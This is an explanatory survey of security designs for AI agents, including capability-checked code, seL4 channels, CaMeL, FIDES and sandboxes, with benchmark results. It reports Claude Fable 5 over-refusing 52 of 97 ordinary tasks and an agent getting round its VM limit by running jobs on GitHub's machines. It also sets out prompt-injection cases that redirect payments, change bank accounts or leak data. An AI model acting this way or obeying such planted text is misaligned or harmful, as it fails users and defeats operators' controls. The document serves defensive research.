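Few people have written Scala with capture checking, so models' training data contains little of it. To find out whether this hurts performance, Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calling on two public benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the agent handles simulated customers of an airline or a shop. In SWE-bench Lite, it repairs 300 real faults in open-source software. The τ²-bench figures are averages over ten runs of each task.

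| Model and test | Ordinary tool calls | Scala programs |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, shop | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, shop | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, shop | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The gains on τ²-bench range from 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The loss on SWE-bench Lite is five repairs out of 300. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to clearly structured results and helpful error messages from the compiler. They think the loss may come from repair work that relies on a shell, which is less natural to express through TACIT's library.

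The comparison changes two things at once, because TACIT's agents both wrote programs and had them checked. Writing programs may help by itself, since a program can combine several steps. To measure how much checking hurts performance, someone would have to compare TACIT's agents with the same agents writing unchecked Scala. The customer-service functions also mostly handle ordinary data such as flight numbers, so these tasks test whether models can write typed Scala more than whether they can work around a withheld capability.

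The compiler rejected between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs across the models and the two kinds of customer, and those programs took between 1.06 and 1.39 retries on average. Many errors were unrelated to security. For example, models often used a dollar sign in text where Scala treats it as the start of a variable name. Checking a program takes less than a second, so most of the delay comes from waiting for the model to write a new version.

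The reusable library has about 1,000 lines, including the wrapper and the connection to the local model. Each new field of work needs its own function descriptions, which take a few hundred lines for the airline or the shop. This is little code to review, but the trusted base also includes the Scala compiler and runtime, which are far larger. Machine-checked proofs show that the basic rules of capture checking are sound, but Odersky and colleagues say the proofs do not yet cover safe mode. The Scala documentation describes capture checking as "still highly experimental and unstable".

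### What the check leaves open

Odersky and colleagues say that an accepted program can still be wrong. The compiler would accept a program that cancels the wrong customer's flight, because cancelling flights is part of the agent's job. It would also accept a false summary of a contract.

A program can also leak a secret through timing. A pure function can't print the secret, but it can take longer when the secret has a certain property, and anyone who measures the delay learns one bit of information about it. TACIT doesn't try to prevent this, and it doesn't fully limit how long a program runs. The newer version has an optional time limit, but a program that only calculates can continue in the background after the limit expires.

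The compiler's guarantee also ends when a program starts another program, such as a version-control tool, because the compiler doesn't check the other program's code. Safety then depends on the list of commands the agent may run. Odersky and colleagues advise keeping that list short and adding a sandbox where security is critical. The limitation is serious for coding agents, which spend much of their time running build tools and tests.

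The wrapper keeps secrets from getting out, but it doesn't stop an agent from damaging them. According to the newer project page, an agent can by default replace the contents of a protected file with its own text, including a file that controls who may log in to the computer. The operator can turn this off.

### LACUNA: checking one action at a time

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of check on code that a model writes to fill gaps in a developer's program. Five of its six authors wrote the TACIT paper. The developer writes an ordinary Scala program and leaves gaps such as `agent[Int]("count the unpaid invoices")`. When the program reaches a gap, the model writes code for it, and the compiler checks this code as if the developer had written it there. The code can therefore use only names that exist at that point and, in this example, must return a whole number.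 It can also contain gaps of its own, which lets a model divide a large task into smaller ones.

The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model that should subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance. The model's code subtracts 50 but then returns a sentence where the program needs a number. In a language that finds such errors only when the code runs, the balance would already be 50 when the error appeared, and a second attempt might subtract another 50. In LACUNA, the balance is still 100 because the compiler rejects the code before any of it runs.

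Ordinary type checking is enough for this. To limit what the model's code can reach, the developer must also turn on capture checking and safe mode. Zhao and colleagues say that without safe mode, people should treat the code like any other untrusted code.

LACUNA did worse than ordinary tool calling on τ²-bench. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, against 90.0% for tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", which is hard to accept given the 14-point gap. On the shop tasks the gap was 22 points, and the compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's code. With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the compiler rejected 89% of the code for one set of telephone-company tasks. These models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off and tried each task once, so the figures aren't directly comparable with TACIT's. They do show that TACIT's small gains don't carry over to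 every design in which a compiler checks the agent's code.

On AgentDojo, attackers succeeded in 7 of 949 trials against LACUNA with Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 1 of 949 with o4-mini-high. Zhao and colleagues explain that the compiler enforces the limits a developer chooses but can't detect whether the developer granted too much. If a task requires permission to send messages, an attacker who misleads the model can still make it send the wrong message.

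## Agents given only the functions a task needs

TACIT requires developers to trust the Scala compiler and runtime, which contain a lot of code. A developer who only controls which functions an agent can call, without checking the agent's programs, can trust much less code. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes teams of agents built on seL4, the small kernel with a machine-checked proof. The kernel blocks any call to a function the agent hasn't been allowed to use, regardless of what the model outputs or what code is running in the agent.

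### One channel for each function

Agent frameworks usually run all their agents and tools in one process, so an attacker who takes over one agent gets the authority of all of them. Alhindi puts each agent and each tool in its own protection domain, a program with its own memory and its own set of capabilities. A protection domain starts with no access to any other. To let an agent use a function, the designer creates a channel, which is a capability to call that function. The kernel checks for the channel on every call, so the agent's code doesn't need its own permission checks, which an attacker could disable.

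Alhindi's main example is a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. The team has five tools: an inbox, the firm's records, a calculator, a bank, and a ledger of who did what.

| Agent | Job | Main functions it can call |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Reads suppliers' emails and passes on the invoices | Read the inbox |
| Invoice | Compares invoices with orders and receipts | Read the records, write to the ledger |
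| Approval | Approves payments | Read the records, approve a payment, write to the ledger |
| Payment | Makes payments | See the bank's status, pay, write to the ledger |
| Coordinator | Takes the user's requests and divides up the work | See the bank's status, change the list of payees, stop an agent, write to the ledger |

The bank tool has four functions, each with its own channels. Approving and paying are separate functions, and the bank requires both, so neither the approval agent nor the payment agent can make a payment alone. If a supplier's email contains an instruction to pay someone, the email agent can't carry it out because it doesn't have the payment function.

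This split would achieve little if the payment agent could pretend to be the approval agent. The kernel prevents this by attaching a number called a badge to every call. The badge identifies the caller, and the caller can't change it. The bank therefore records each approval under the agent that made it, even if that agent claims to be another.

Agents hand each other work through shared memory. Each pair of agents that may work together has one region for tasks and another for replies, and each agent can write to only one of them. If an agent tries to write anywhere else, the kernel reports a fault to a supervisor program, which leaves the agent stopped. Each agent also has its own budget of processor time, and tools run on the time of whichever agent called them. An agent that makes too many tool calls therefore uses up only its own budget, and the others can still run.

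The designer lists the tools and links in a short file, and Alhindi's software builds the complete system from that file before the system starts. For the payment team, the system has 22 protection domains connected by 43 channels. The full list of their capabilities is 60,207 lines long, so people are unlikely to read it, but a program can analyse it.

### The AgentDojo test

Alhindi tested this kind of limit by running AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks three times each. These include 249 pairings of a task with an attack. The agent ran on the seL4 kernel, while AgentDojo's simulated world stayed on an ordinary computer. In one setup the agent had a channel for every function, and in the other it had channels only for the functions its current task needed. The model was given the same list of functions in both, so the setups differed only in what the kernel allowed.

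| | Every function | Only the task's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 358 of 747 (48%) | 52 of 747 (7%) |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Attacks that succeeded when a script controlled the agent | 248 of 249 | 67 of those 248 |

When given only the task's functions, the fooled model tried 2,095 times to call others, and the kernel refused every call. These refusals stopped 233 of the 358 attacks that had succeeded in the other setup. Another 90 failed even though the kernel refused no call the attack needed, for example because the model didn't follow the injected text that time.

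For the last row, Alhindi removed this element of luck by replacing the model with a script that did the user's task and then made every call the attacker's goal required. The kernel stopped 181 of 248 attacks, or 73%. The remaining 27% is a better guide than the 7% to what a capable and determined attacker could do, because the 7% partly reflects the model's failure to carry out attacks that were open to it. A model that pursued a harmful goal of its own would probably behave more like the script.

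Alhindi says the limits did not significantly reduce the number of tasks completed. That is true in the statistical sense, since a gap of 10 percentage points on 37 tasks could easily be chance (p = 0.267). But a test this small would often miss a real loss of 10 points, so it doesn't show that the loss is zero. Some loss is plausible, because the model was shown functions it couldn't use and sometimes tried to finish a task with them.

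The choice of functions was also a best case, because Alhindi took them from AgentDojo's reference solution to each task, whereas a developer usually has to choose before knowing the task. All the runs used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so newer models could have quite different rates of successful attacks and completed tasks.

The test provides little evidence about seL4 itself, because none of the attacks tried to break the kernel. Any correctly written filter that refused the same calls should give similar results. The reason to use seL4 is its smaller trusted base. Alhindi's prototype doesn't yet have the full benefit of seL4's proofs. It is a debugging build on an emulated processor, in a configuration the proofs don't cover, and nobody has finished verifying the code that sets up the channels.

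### Attacks that use permitted functions

Every successful attack against the limited agent used only functions that the user's own task needed. About half used `send_money`, which the agent had so that it could pay a bill. The attacker got the agent to send the money to the wrong account. A capability for `send_money` doesn't restrict who receives the money.

This is a confused deputy problem, and removing more functions can't fix it without preventing the agent from paying bills. A sandbox doesn't help either, because the payment leaves through a route that the operator deliberately opened. The same problem can arise when an agent combines several functions. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes an attack in which hidden text on a web page leads an agent to read a file and send a request to a web address, both normal actions.

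OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether popular software for building agents makes this distinction, using the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. The audit looked at whether anything checks by default that each specific tool call a model requests is allowed, including its amount and recipient.

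LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the inputs to each call are right for the task. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the requested tool by name and run it, at most checking that the inputs have the right form. Such a check can confirm that an account number is text, but not that the account belongs to the right person. Stripe's toolkit adds restricted keys and a list of permitted actions. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

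In a demonstration with a simulated shop, Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed script in place of a fooled model. The script requested a change to the account that receives the shop's earnings, and LangChain made the change. Mellafe Zuvic then put a program called ScopeGate between the model and the tools. ScopeGate checks each call's inputs against lists written by the operator, enforces a maximum payment, and blocks the call if anything goes wrong during the check. It blocked the change because the new account wasn't on the list.

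ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an AI attacker that could read why earlier calls were refused. However, the prepared attempts had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was not a valid number.

The audit is one independent researcher's work, and Stripe may carry out further checks on its own servers. Mellafe Zuvic presents the results as design choices that leave the check to the developer, not as security flaws. Developers can add the check themselves, but they may not realize they need to if they have already chosen the agent's tools carefully.

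In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) similarly found that none of three frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, confines a hijacked agent by default. They ran LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, did somewhat better because it ties each credential to one server, but it doesn't narrow the credential when one agent hands work to another. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product that addresses this problem.

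A list of approved recipients would stop many of the `send_money` attacks, but someone has to keep it up to date. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the list may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, because an attacker who can mislead the model could then change the list. Alhindi's payment team does not meet this condition, because its coordinator, an agent, can edit the bank's list of payees.

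The list may also be wrong. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), which proposes a similar checkpoint in front of tools, acknowledges that automatic checks can find badly written rules but can't determine what the organisation intended. For some tasks, no list is possible. If a user asks an agent to pay a new plumber's invoice, the correct account appears only in the invoice, which is also where an attacker would put a false one.

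### Planning before reading: CaMeL

A system can track where each value came from instead of listing approved values. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which does this.

CaMeL uses two models. The planning model sees the user's request and writes a short Python program to carry it out, before anyone has read any outside data. The other model reads the data but can't call tools. For a request to send Bob a summary of some meeting notes, the planning model might write something like this:

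```python
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
summary = reading_model("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email(to="bob@example.com", body=summary)
```

Suppose the notes contain an attacker's hidden instruction to email them to someone else. As with TACIT's local model, the instruction can spoil the summary but can't trigger an email. The planning model never sees the notes, and the attacker can't add a line to the program, which already specifies who will receive the summary.

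The attacker can still affect the values the program handles. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to everyone named in the notes, a false name in the notes would add a wrong recipient. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which attaches tags to each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, one kind of tag records the value's sources and the other records who is allowed to read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they are labels on data, not references that let a program act.

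Each tool has a policy, a small function that checks the tags before the tool runs. A policy could block emailing the summary to anyone who isn't allowed to read the notes, or block a payment if the recipient's account came from an email. This would stop many of the attacks that got past Alhindi's kernel. Odersky and colleagues describe this approach and TACIT's as complementary.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that a large organisation with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. Without policies, though, CaMeL's protection depends on how specific the planning model's program is.

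*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, describes a successful attack on CaMeL with its policies switched off. The user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote its program without seeing the file, so it included a branch for each tool, and the file's text determined which branches ran. This in effect let the file's text control the tools, as it could in an ordinary agent. Garby, Gordon and Sands also found that CaMeL's interpreter can sometimes treat a value as trusted when it depends on untrusted data.

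### What CaMeL costs in tasks

CaMeL makes some tasks harder because the planning model must write the whole program before it sees any results. An ordinary agent can read a file, find that it needs another one, and open it. CaMeL's program can do that only if the planning model provided for it in advance. The planning model also needs a description of the format of each tool's results, which developers have to write for every tool.

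In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. Across five models, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better models seem to plan around the restriction more successfully. The tests had no policies switched on, and policies would probably have increased the loss.

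*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, found a much larger drop in task completion. On AgentDojo, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. No single figure describes how much CaMeL reduces task completion, because its score on this benchmark can range from excellent to almost zero depending on the model and tasks. Odersky and colleagues' comparison with TACIT also showed this variation.

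CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and CaMeL's median task needed 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output.

### Labelling what the agent has read: FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the ordinary loop, in which a model chooses each action after seeing the results of the last. FIDES gives every piece of data a label that says whether it is trusted and who may read it. A text based on several sources is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read every source may read the text. For example, if Ann, Bob and Cal may read one document, and Bob, Cal and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cal may read a text based on both.

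Once a model has read an untrusted email, an attacker could control its later decisions, so FIDES would have to block it from doing anything consequential. To avoid this, FIDES puts the email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it. It can also have a separate model with no tools answer a question about the contents.

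The developer can restrict that answer to yes or no, for instance when the question is whether the email asks for a meeting. An attacker can then cause a wrong answer but can't send the planning model an instruction. *Twin Agent* (2026) similarly lets an agent that reads untrusted text pass only limited hints to the agent that acts.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 genuinely successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. With FIDES, the share of completed tasks fell from 75% to 59% in the simulated office and from 98.8% to 52.5% in the bank. Many of the bank failures were by design, because those tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES can't distinguish the user's real bill from an attacker's forgery.

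Garby, Gordon and Sands point out that CaMeL has the same difficulty with payments directed by a document. They consider this a limit of all defences that track the flow of data, because the user did ask the agent to follow the document. The tags can show that an account number came from the invoice, which the user already knew, but someone still has to check whether the invoice is genuine.

### When safe agents form an unsafe team

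A developer can also avoid dangerous combinations of powers in a single agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that within one session an agent should have at most two of three properties:

- It reads text that outsiders could have written.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that can read untrusted input, access private data and send data out could read a malicious email, collect private files and send them to the attacker. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this attack. Meta's rule against combining all three is meant only for prompt injection, and Meta says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. It also wouldn't stop an agent with a harmful goal of its own, since that agent needs no instructions from outside.

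If a task needs all three properties, Meta recommends having a person approve the agent's actions or using another reliable check. Human approval may not be reliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules for what an agent could do, and 114 of their 140 rules required the agent to ask them each time. Under these rules, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, 133 of which the participants had personally approved.

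Every agent in Alhindi's payment team follows the Rule of Two. The email agent reads outsiders' text but can't see the firm's records or make payments. The other four can see private data and change things but don't read email. The team as a whole still has all three properties because the agents pass text to each other.

Alhindi wrote a program that checks for this problem before the team of agents starts. It reads the list of capabilities and shared memory that the kernel will enforce, and draws an arrow from one agent to another wherever text can pass from the first to the second. It then follows the arrows to find all the agents that untrusted text can reach and all the agents that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if any agent in both groups can change something or send something out.

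In the payment team, four of the five agents fail this test. The email agent passes text to the invoice agent, which passes text to the coordinator. The invoice agent also writes notes in the ledger, which the approval and payment agents can read. The designer had a good reason to allow each of these connections.

To test whether an attacker could use these paths, Alhindi put a malicious email in the inbox, with a genuine invoice from a supplier and a note telling AI assistants to change the supplier's bank account. The note passed through two agents and reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in 7 of those. The attacker received no money during the test because the team had approved each invoice with the old account on file, but the supplier's next payment would have gone to the new account.

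Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a parser, an ordinary program with no model. It extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email and discards everything else. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed.

The note no longer had a path to the agents, which is stronger evidence than the forty clean runs, since an attack that works a few percent of the time could also produce forty clean runs. This assumes the parser works correctly, so the parser is part of the trusted base. Alhindi's checking program doesn't verify that the parser works and treats its output as safe.

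The parser also discards legitimate information. If a supplier changes banks and says so in an email, the team won't find out, and someone at the firm will have to update the account. This tradeoff is probably worthwhile for paying invoices. But a team that answers customers' letters needs the full text, and in that case Alhindi suggests removing private data or the power to act from any agent that the text can reach.

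CaMeL has the same weakness when agents work in teams. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which each agent used CaMeL without policies, and asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applications over Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applications database. The agent in charge of the team never read the summary, but its program inserted the summary into a message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the attacker's instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

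The repaired version gives agents two ways to communicate. Instructions go in a message, which the interpreter rejects if any of it came from a tool. Data goes in separate variables that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. The tests of both versions used AgentDojo tasks adapted for teams of agents, with 949 attacks for each model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With separate instructions and data |
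|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Using CaMeL in each agent stopped nearly all the attacks, and the rest all crossed from one agent to another in this way. On AssetOpsBench, the repair lowered the task completion rate by an average of 3.2 percentage points beyond the drop CaMeL had already caused, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

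The newest models, in the bottom two rows, resisted almost every attack without this protection, and CaMeL lowered their AssetOpsBench scores by about 13 points. They may still need it, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and widely known, while real attackers adjust their methods to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model tested. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks, so its behaviour here may not be typical.

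Agents can influence each other without exchanging messages. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that coding agents often work on the same files, so text that one agent saves can mislead another. It proposes a defence that records how far to trust each file.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses an outside program to record what a team of agents has done and block certain combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then sending something out. This worked only when the list of forbidden combinations was complete. Removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

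Such a check works only if someone can see the whole team. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that even if we could show that each agent is safe on its own, we would still know nothing about what they can do as a group. A monitor that reads everything the agents read would help, but the agents may belong to different companies, each with its own safety measures.

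Alhindi avoids this problem by having one designer choose all the agents, tools and links before the team starts work. That suits an accounts office with a steady routine. But an agent that creates helpers or writes its own tools as it works doesn't have a fixed set of functions to check in advance.

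## The case for granting broad powers inside a sandbox

A coding agent fixing a failing test may need to install a package, start a database, compile the program with different settings and write a script to search the logs. Nobody knows at the start which of these steps the job will require. A developer could write a separate function for each, but the list would never be complete. Some of the functions would also give the agent almost as much power as a shell, because a build tool or test runner runs whatever code the project contains, including code the agent has just written. Supporters of containment therefore give the agent a shell and the usual tools, and run all of it inside one sandbox.

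### The argument from generality

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a coding agent is of limited use without access to files, a shell and the network. It separates how likely an agent is to do harm from how much harm it could do. Better training and safeguards have made harm less likely, but the possible damage grows with every power the agent gets. Anthropic's engineers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused to do a year earlier. The paper argues that if a boundary can cap the damage, the useful work is often worth the remaining risk.

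Willison (2026), a programmer who has tested many sandboxes, asked Claude Fable 5, running in Anthropic's cloud service, to try out a product that runs small virtual machines. The agent was inside a virtual machine that could not run another one. It worked out that GitHub's test computers could, so it wrote a temporary job for them, collected the results and deleted the job. A designer choosing functions for an agent that evaluates software would probably not have included one for running jobs on GitHub's test computers.

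A boundary around a process also covers every program that process starts. The compiler, the package manager and a ten-year-old script all run inside it unchanged, whereas Joe-E and TACIT need code that passes their checks. The agent's own software can also run unchanged. Pirch and colleagues describe a group of projects that run an existing agent inside a secure enclosure. The projects' developers reason that adding security to a finished agent is difficult and error-prone, and that cutting its features would make it less useful.

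Once an agent has a shell, the other ways of limiting it look weak. One is to list commands that are safe to run without asking. Willison describes an agent from the data company Snowflake that had such a list, but text planted in a code repository got the agent to run a malicious program through a command on the list. Lists of forbidden commands can be bypassed too. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a test of 1,709 such lists from public code. Between 69% and 98.6% of them had gaps, depending on the kind of workaround.

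Another way is to ask the user for approval, but Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw. A second model can review the commands instead. Claude Code's auto mode does this and stops about 83% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Willison reports an attack on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says the attack works 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the agent from doing so.

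The operating system applies a sandbox's limits to the running process, whatever the model wrote and whatever the program turns out to do, so the sandbox doesn't have to interpret the command. Because an approved command can do less harm within these limits, the agent needs to ask for permission less often. Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission requests after it added a sandbox to Claude Code.

A single boundary does not quite fit every program. Some tools need a kernel feature that the sandbox lacks, and others ignore the settings that direct traffic through its network filter. Makers let users exempt particular commands to get around these problems, but each exemption leaves a gap in the boundary.

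### What stands between the agent and the host

A program makes a system call, a request to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or send data. Linux has several hundred kinds of system call. The main sandboxes differ in which kernel receives these calls and in what an attacker would have to defeat to reach the host, the machine the sandbox runs on. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) describes four layers: the agent's programs, the kernel that handles their system calls, the software that runs the sandbox, and the host's kernel.

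The lightest kind of sandbox restricts an ordinary process. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap starts a command with its own namespaces, which are private views of the machine's resources. The command might be able to write to the project folder but only read other folders, with no network access. Another mechanism, seccomp, can make the kernel reject any kind of system call that isn't on a list. On a Mac, a built-in framework called Seatbelt enforces similar rules. These sandboxes start almost instantly, but the command still makes system calls directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw in how the kernel handles a permitted call could let an attacker escape.

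A container uses the same Linux mechanisms to build a whole environment, with its own files, installed programs and list of processes. A program called a container runtime, such as runc, sets this up. The container still shares the host's kernel, so a program inside it that checks the Linux version gets the host's. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks some system calls by default but allows 361 kinds unconditionally. Public databases recorded about 3,500 flaws in the Linux kernel in the two years to May 2026, and any that an ordinary program can trigger is a possible way out of a container.

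gVisor, from Google, adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program, which is why engineers call it a user-space kernel. When the agent's program makes a system call, gVisor passes it to this program, the Sentry, which imitates Linux and does most of the work itself. The Sentry makes calls to the host's kernel only when it has to, and a filter limits it to 84 kinds. An attacker would usually have to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in one of those 84. In return, some software doesn't run, because the Sentry doesn't imitate every feature of Linux.

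A virtual machine has its own kernel, and features of the processor keep its memory separate from the host's. The agent's programs make their system calls to this guest kernel, not directly to the host. Another program, the virtual machine monitor, supplies a virtual disk and network card and passes their traffic to the real ones. Firecracker, an open-source monitor from Amazon, runs "microVMs" with only a few simple devices, which leaves less code to attack. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to find a flaw in the monitor or in the host's support for virtual machines. Even taking over Firecracker doesn't give the attacker full access to the host, because a filter limits Firecracker to 55 kinds of system call.

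Anthropic's guide to these options rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation, but it has drawbacks. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and corporate customers found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring.

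Designers also have to decide whether to run the agent's loop inside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork ran the loop in the virtual machine, so no program outside could grant an exception. But if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop outside but kept code execution in the virtual machine. Willison, working with the research lab Prime Radiant, has released three sandboxes with the same arrangement for Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent Pi.

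### Allowlists and throwaway environments

Cutting off the network is the simplest way to stop an agent from sending data out, but an agent that installs packages needs a connection. The usual compromise is an allowlist, a list of hosts the agent's programs may contact. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested host name against the list. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can identify the site a command contacts but can't detect whether the command is downloading a package or uploading the user's files.

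Whoever controls a host name can change which machine it leads to. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that lead back to the user's own computer, and Codex has a similar check. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the check in Codex reduces but can't eliminate the risk that an attacker redirects a name after approval.

A sandbox can also be temporary. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for the session. This prevents the agent from doing lasting damage to the user's computer, but also from working on the files stored there. Codex's cloud version runs each job in two phases. First, a setup program installs packages, with access to the network and any passwords it needs. The system then removes the passwords and, by default, turns off the network before the agent starts.

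Researchers have made it quick to undo an agent's work. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, which saves only what has changed since the last save and can return to an earlier state in a few milliseconds. Restoring an earlier state can't recall a message or payment that the agent has already sent, and it doesn't clean up anything that several sandboxes share. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on a case in which agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared store of packages.

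### Five products compared

A company that wants to sandbox an agent usually buys or downloads a product built on one of these mechanisms. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five such products in May 2026. They ran each on the same Linux server with its default settings, and assumed one company was running untrusted code on its own machines. They left out attacks by one customer on another and attacks that read secrets from the physical behaviour of the processor.

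They measured six things: how much of the host the sandbox uses, what it reveals about the host, which extra protections an operator can add, what flaws researchers have published, how quickly fixes reach the product, and how much public automated testing its core software gets. For the first, they recorded the system calls each product's software made to the host's kernel during a light test and a heavy test. The light test ran a text-printing command 100 times, and the heavy test loaded two large Python libraries 100 times.

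| Product | Enclosure | Kinds of host call, light test | Kinds of host call, heavy test | Host details revealed, of 28 checks | Flaws published in two years | State of its core software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 5 | 8 | 1 | 2 | Same version for more than 471 days |
| e2b, self-hosted | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 13 | 0 | 2 | Same version for 399 days |
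| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 22 | 25 | 0 | 0 | Updated every one to three months |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 33 | 41 | 2 | 3 | Current, with no delay |
| Daytona | Container (runc) | 57 | 62 | 10 | 4 | Current |

The number of host calls varied with the type of sandbox. The microVMs needed the fewest, because most of the work happened in the guest kernel, and the container needed the most. The types ranked in the same order for information leaks. Daytona's ten leaks included the serial numbers of the server's disks, which would let a program recognise the same machine later.

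A low count of host calls doesn't make a product hard to attack, though. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked 14 features that attackers have used to take over Linux kernels or escape containers. Programs inside arrakis, which had the lowest count, could reach 12 of them, more than in any other product. One was the interface for creating further virtual machines, which arrakis left open by default. Programs inside gVisor could reach only 5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the microVMs, because most of those features are in the guest's own kernel, and an attacker who took over that kernel would still have to escape the guest.

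The flaw counts also need careful interpretation because the flaws differ in kind. All four of runc's flaws and both of Firecracker's could help a program get out of a container, but none of gVisor's three could. Firecracker has the strictest system call filter of the five, but its flaws were in its own code, and a filter doesn't correct mistakes there.

Arrakis and self-hosted e2b had each stayed on one version for more than a year, so their operators received none of the fixes released in that time. Cloud Hypervisor's developers published 12 releases during the 471 days that arrakis went without an update. At the time of the comparison, the two serious flaws left unfixed in arrakis had been public for only about 90 days and 7 days, and the one in e2b for about 44 days. The developers of Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker had released their fixes on the day they announced the flaws, so the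 delay came entirely from arrakis and e2b, which are built on them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov couldn't find out which version e2b's own cloud service uses.

Daytona, the weakest enclosure, was up to date because it gets runc from Docker, whose recent versions include the fixes. But it starts its containers in a privileged mode that switches off several of Docker's normal protections. An operator would have to change Daytona's source code to add five of the seven extra protections in the comparison. Operators therefore can't tell from the kind of enclosure whether it has recent fixes, since even a strong one can have old flaws.

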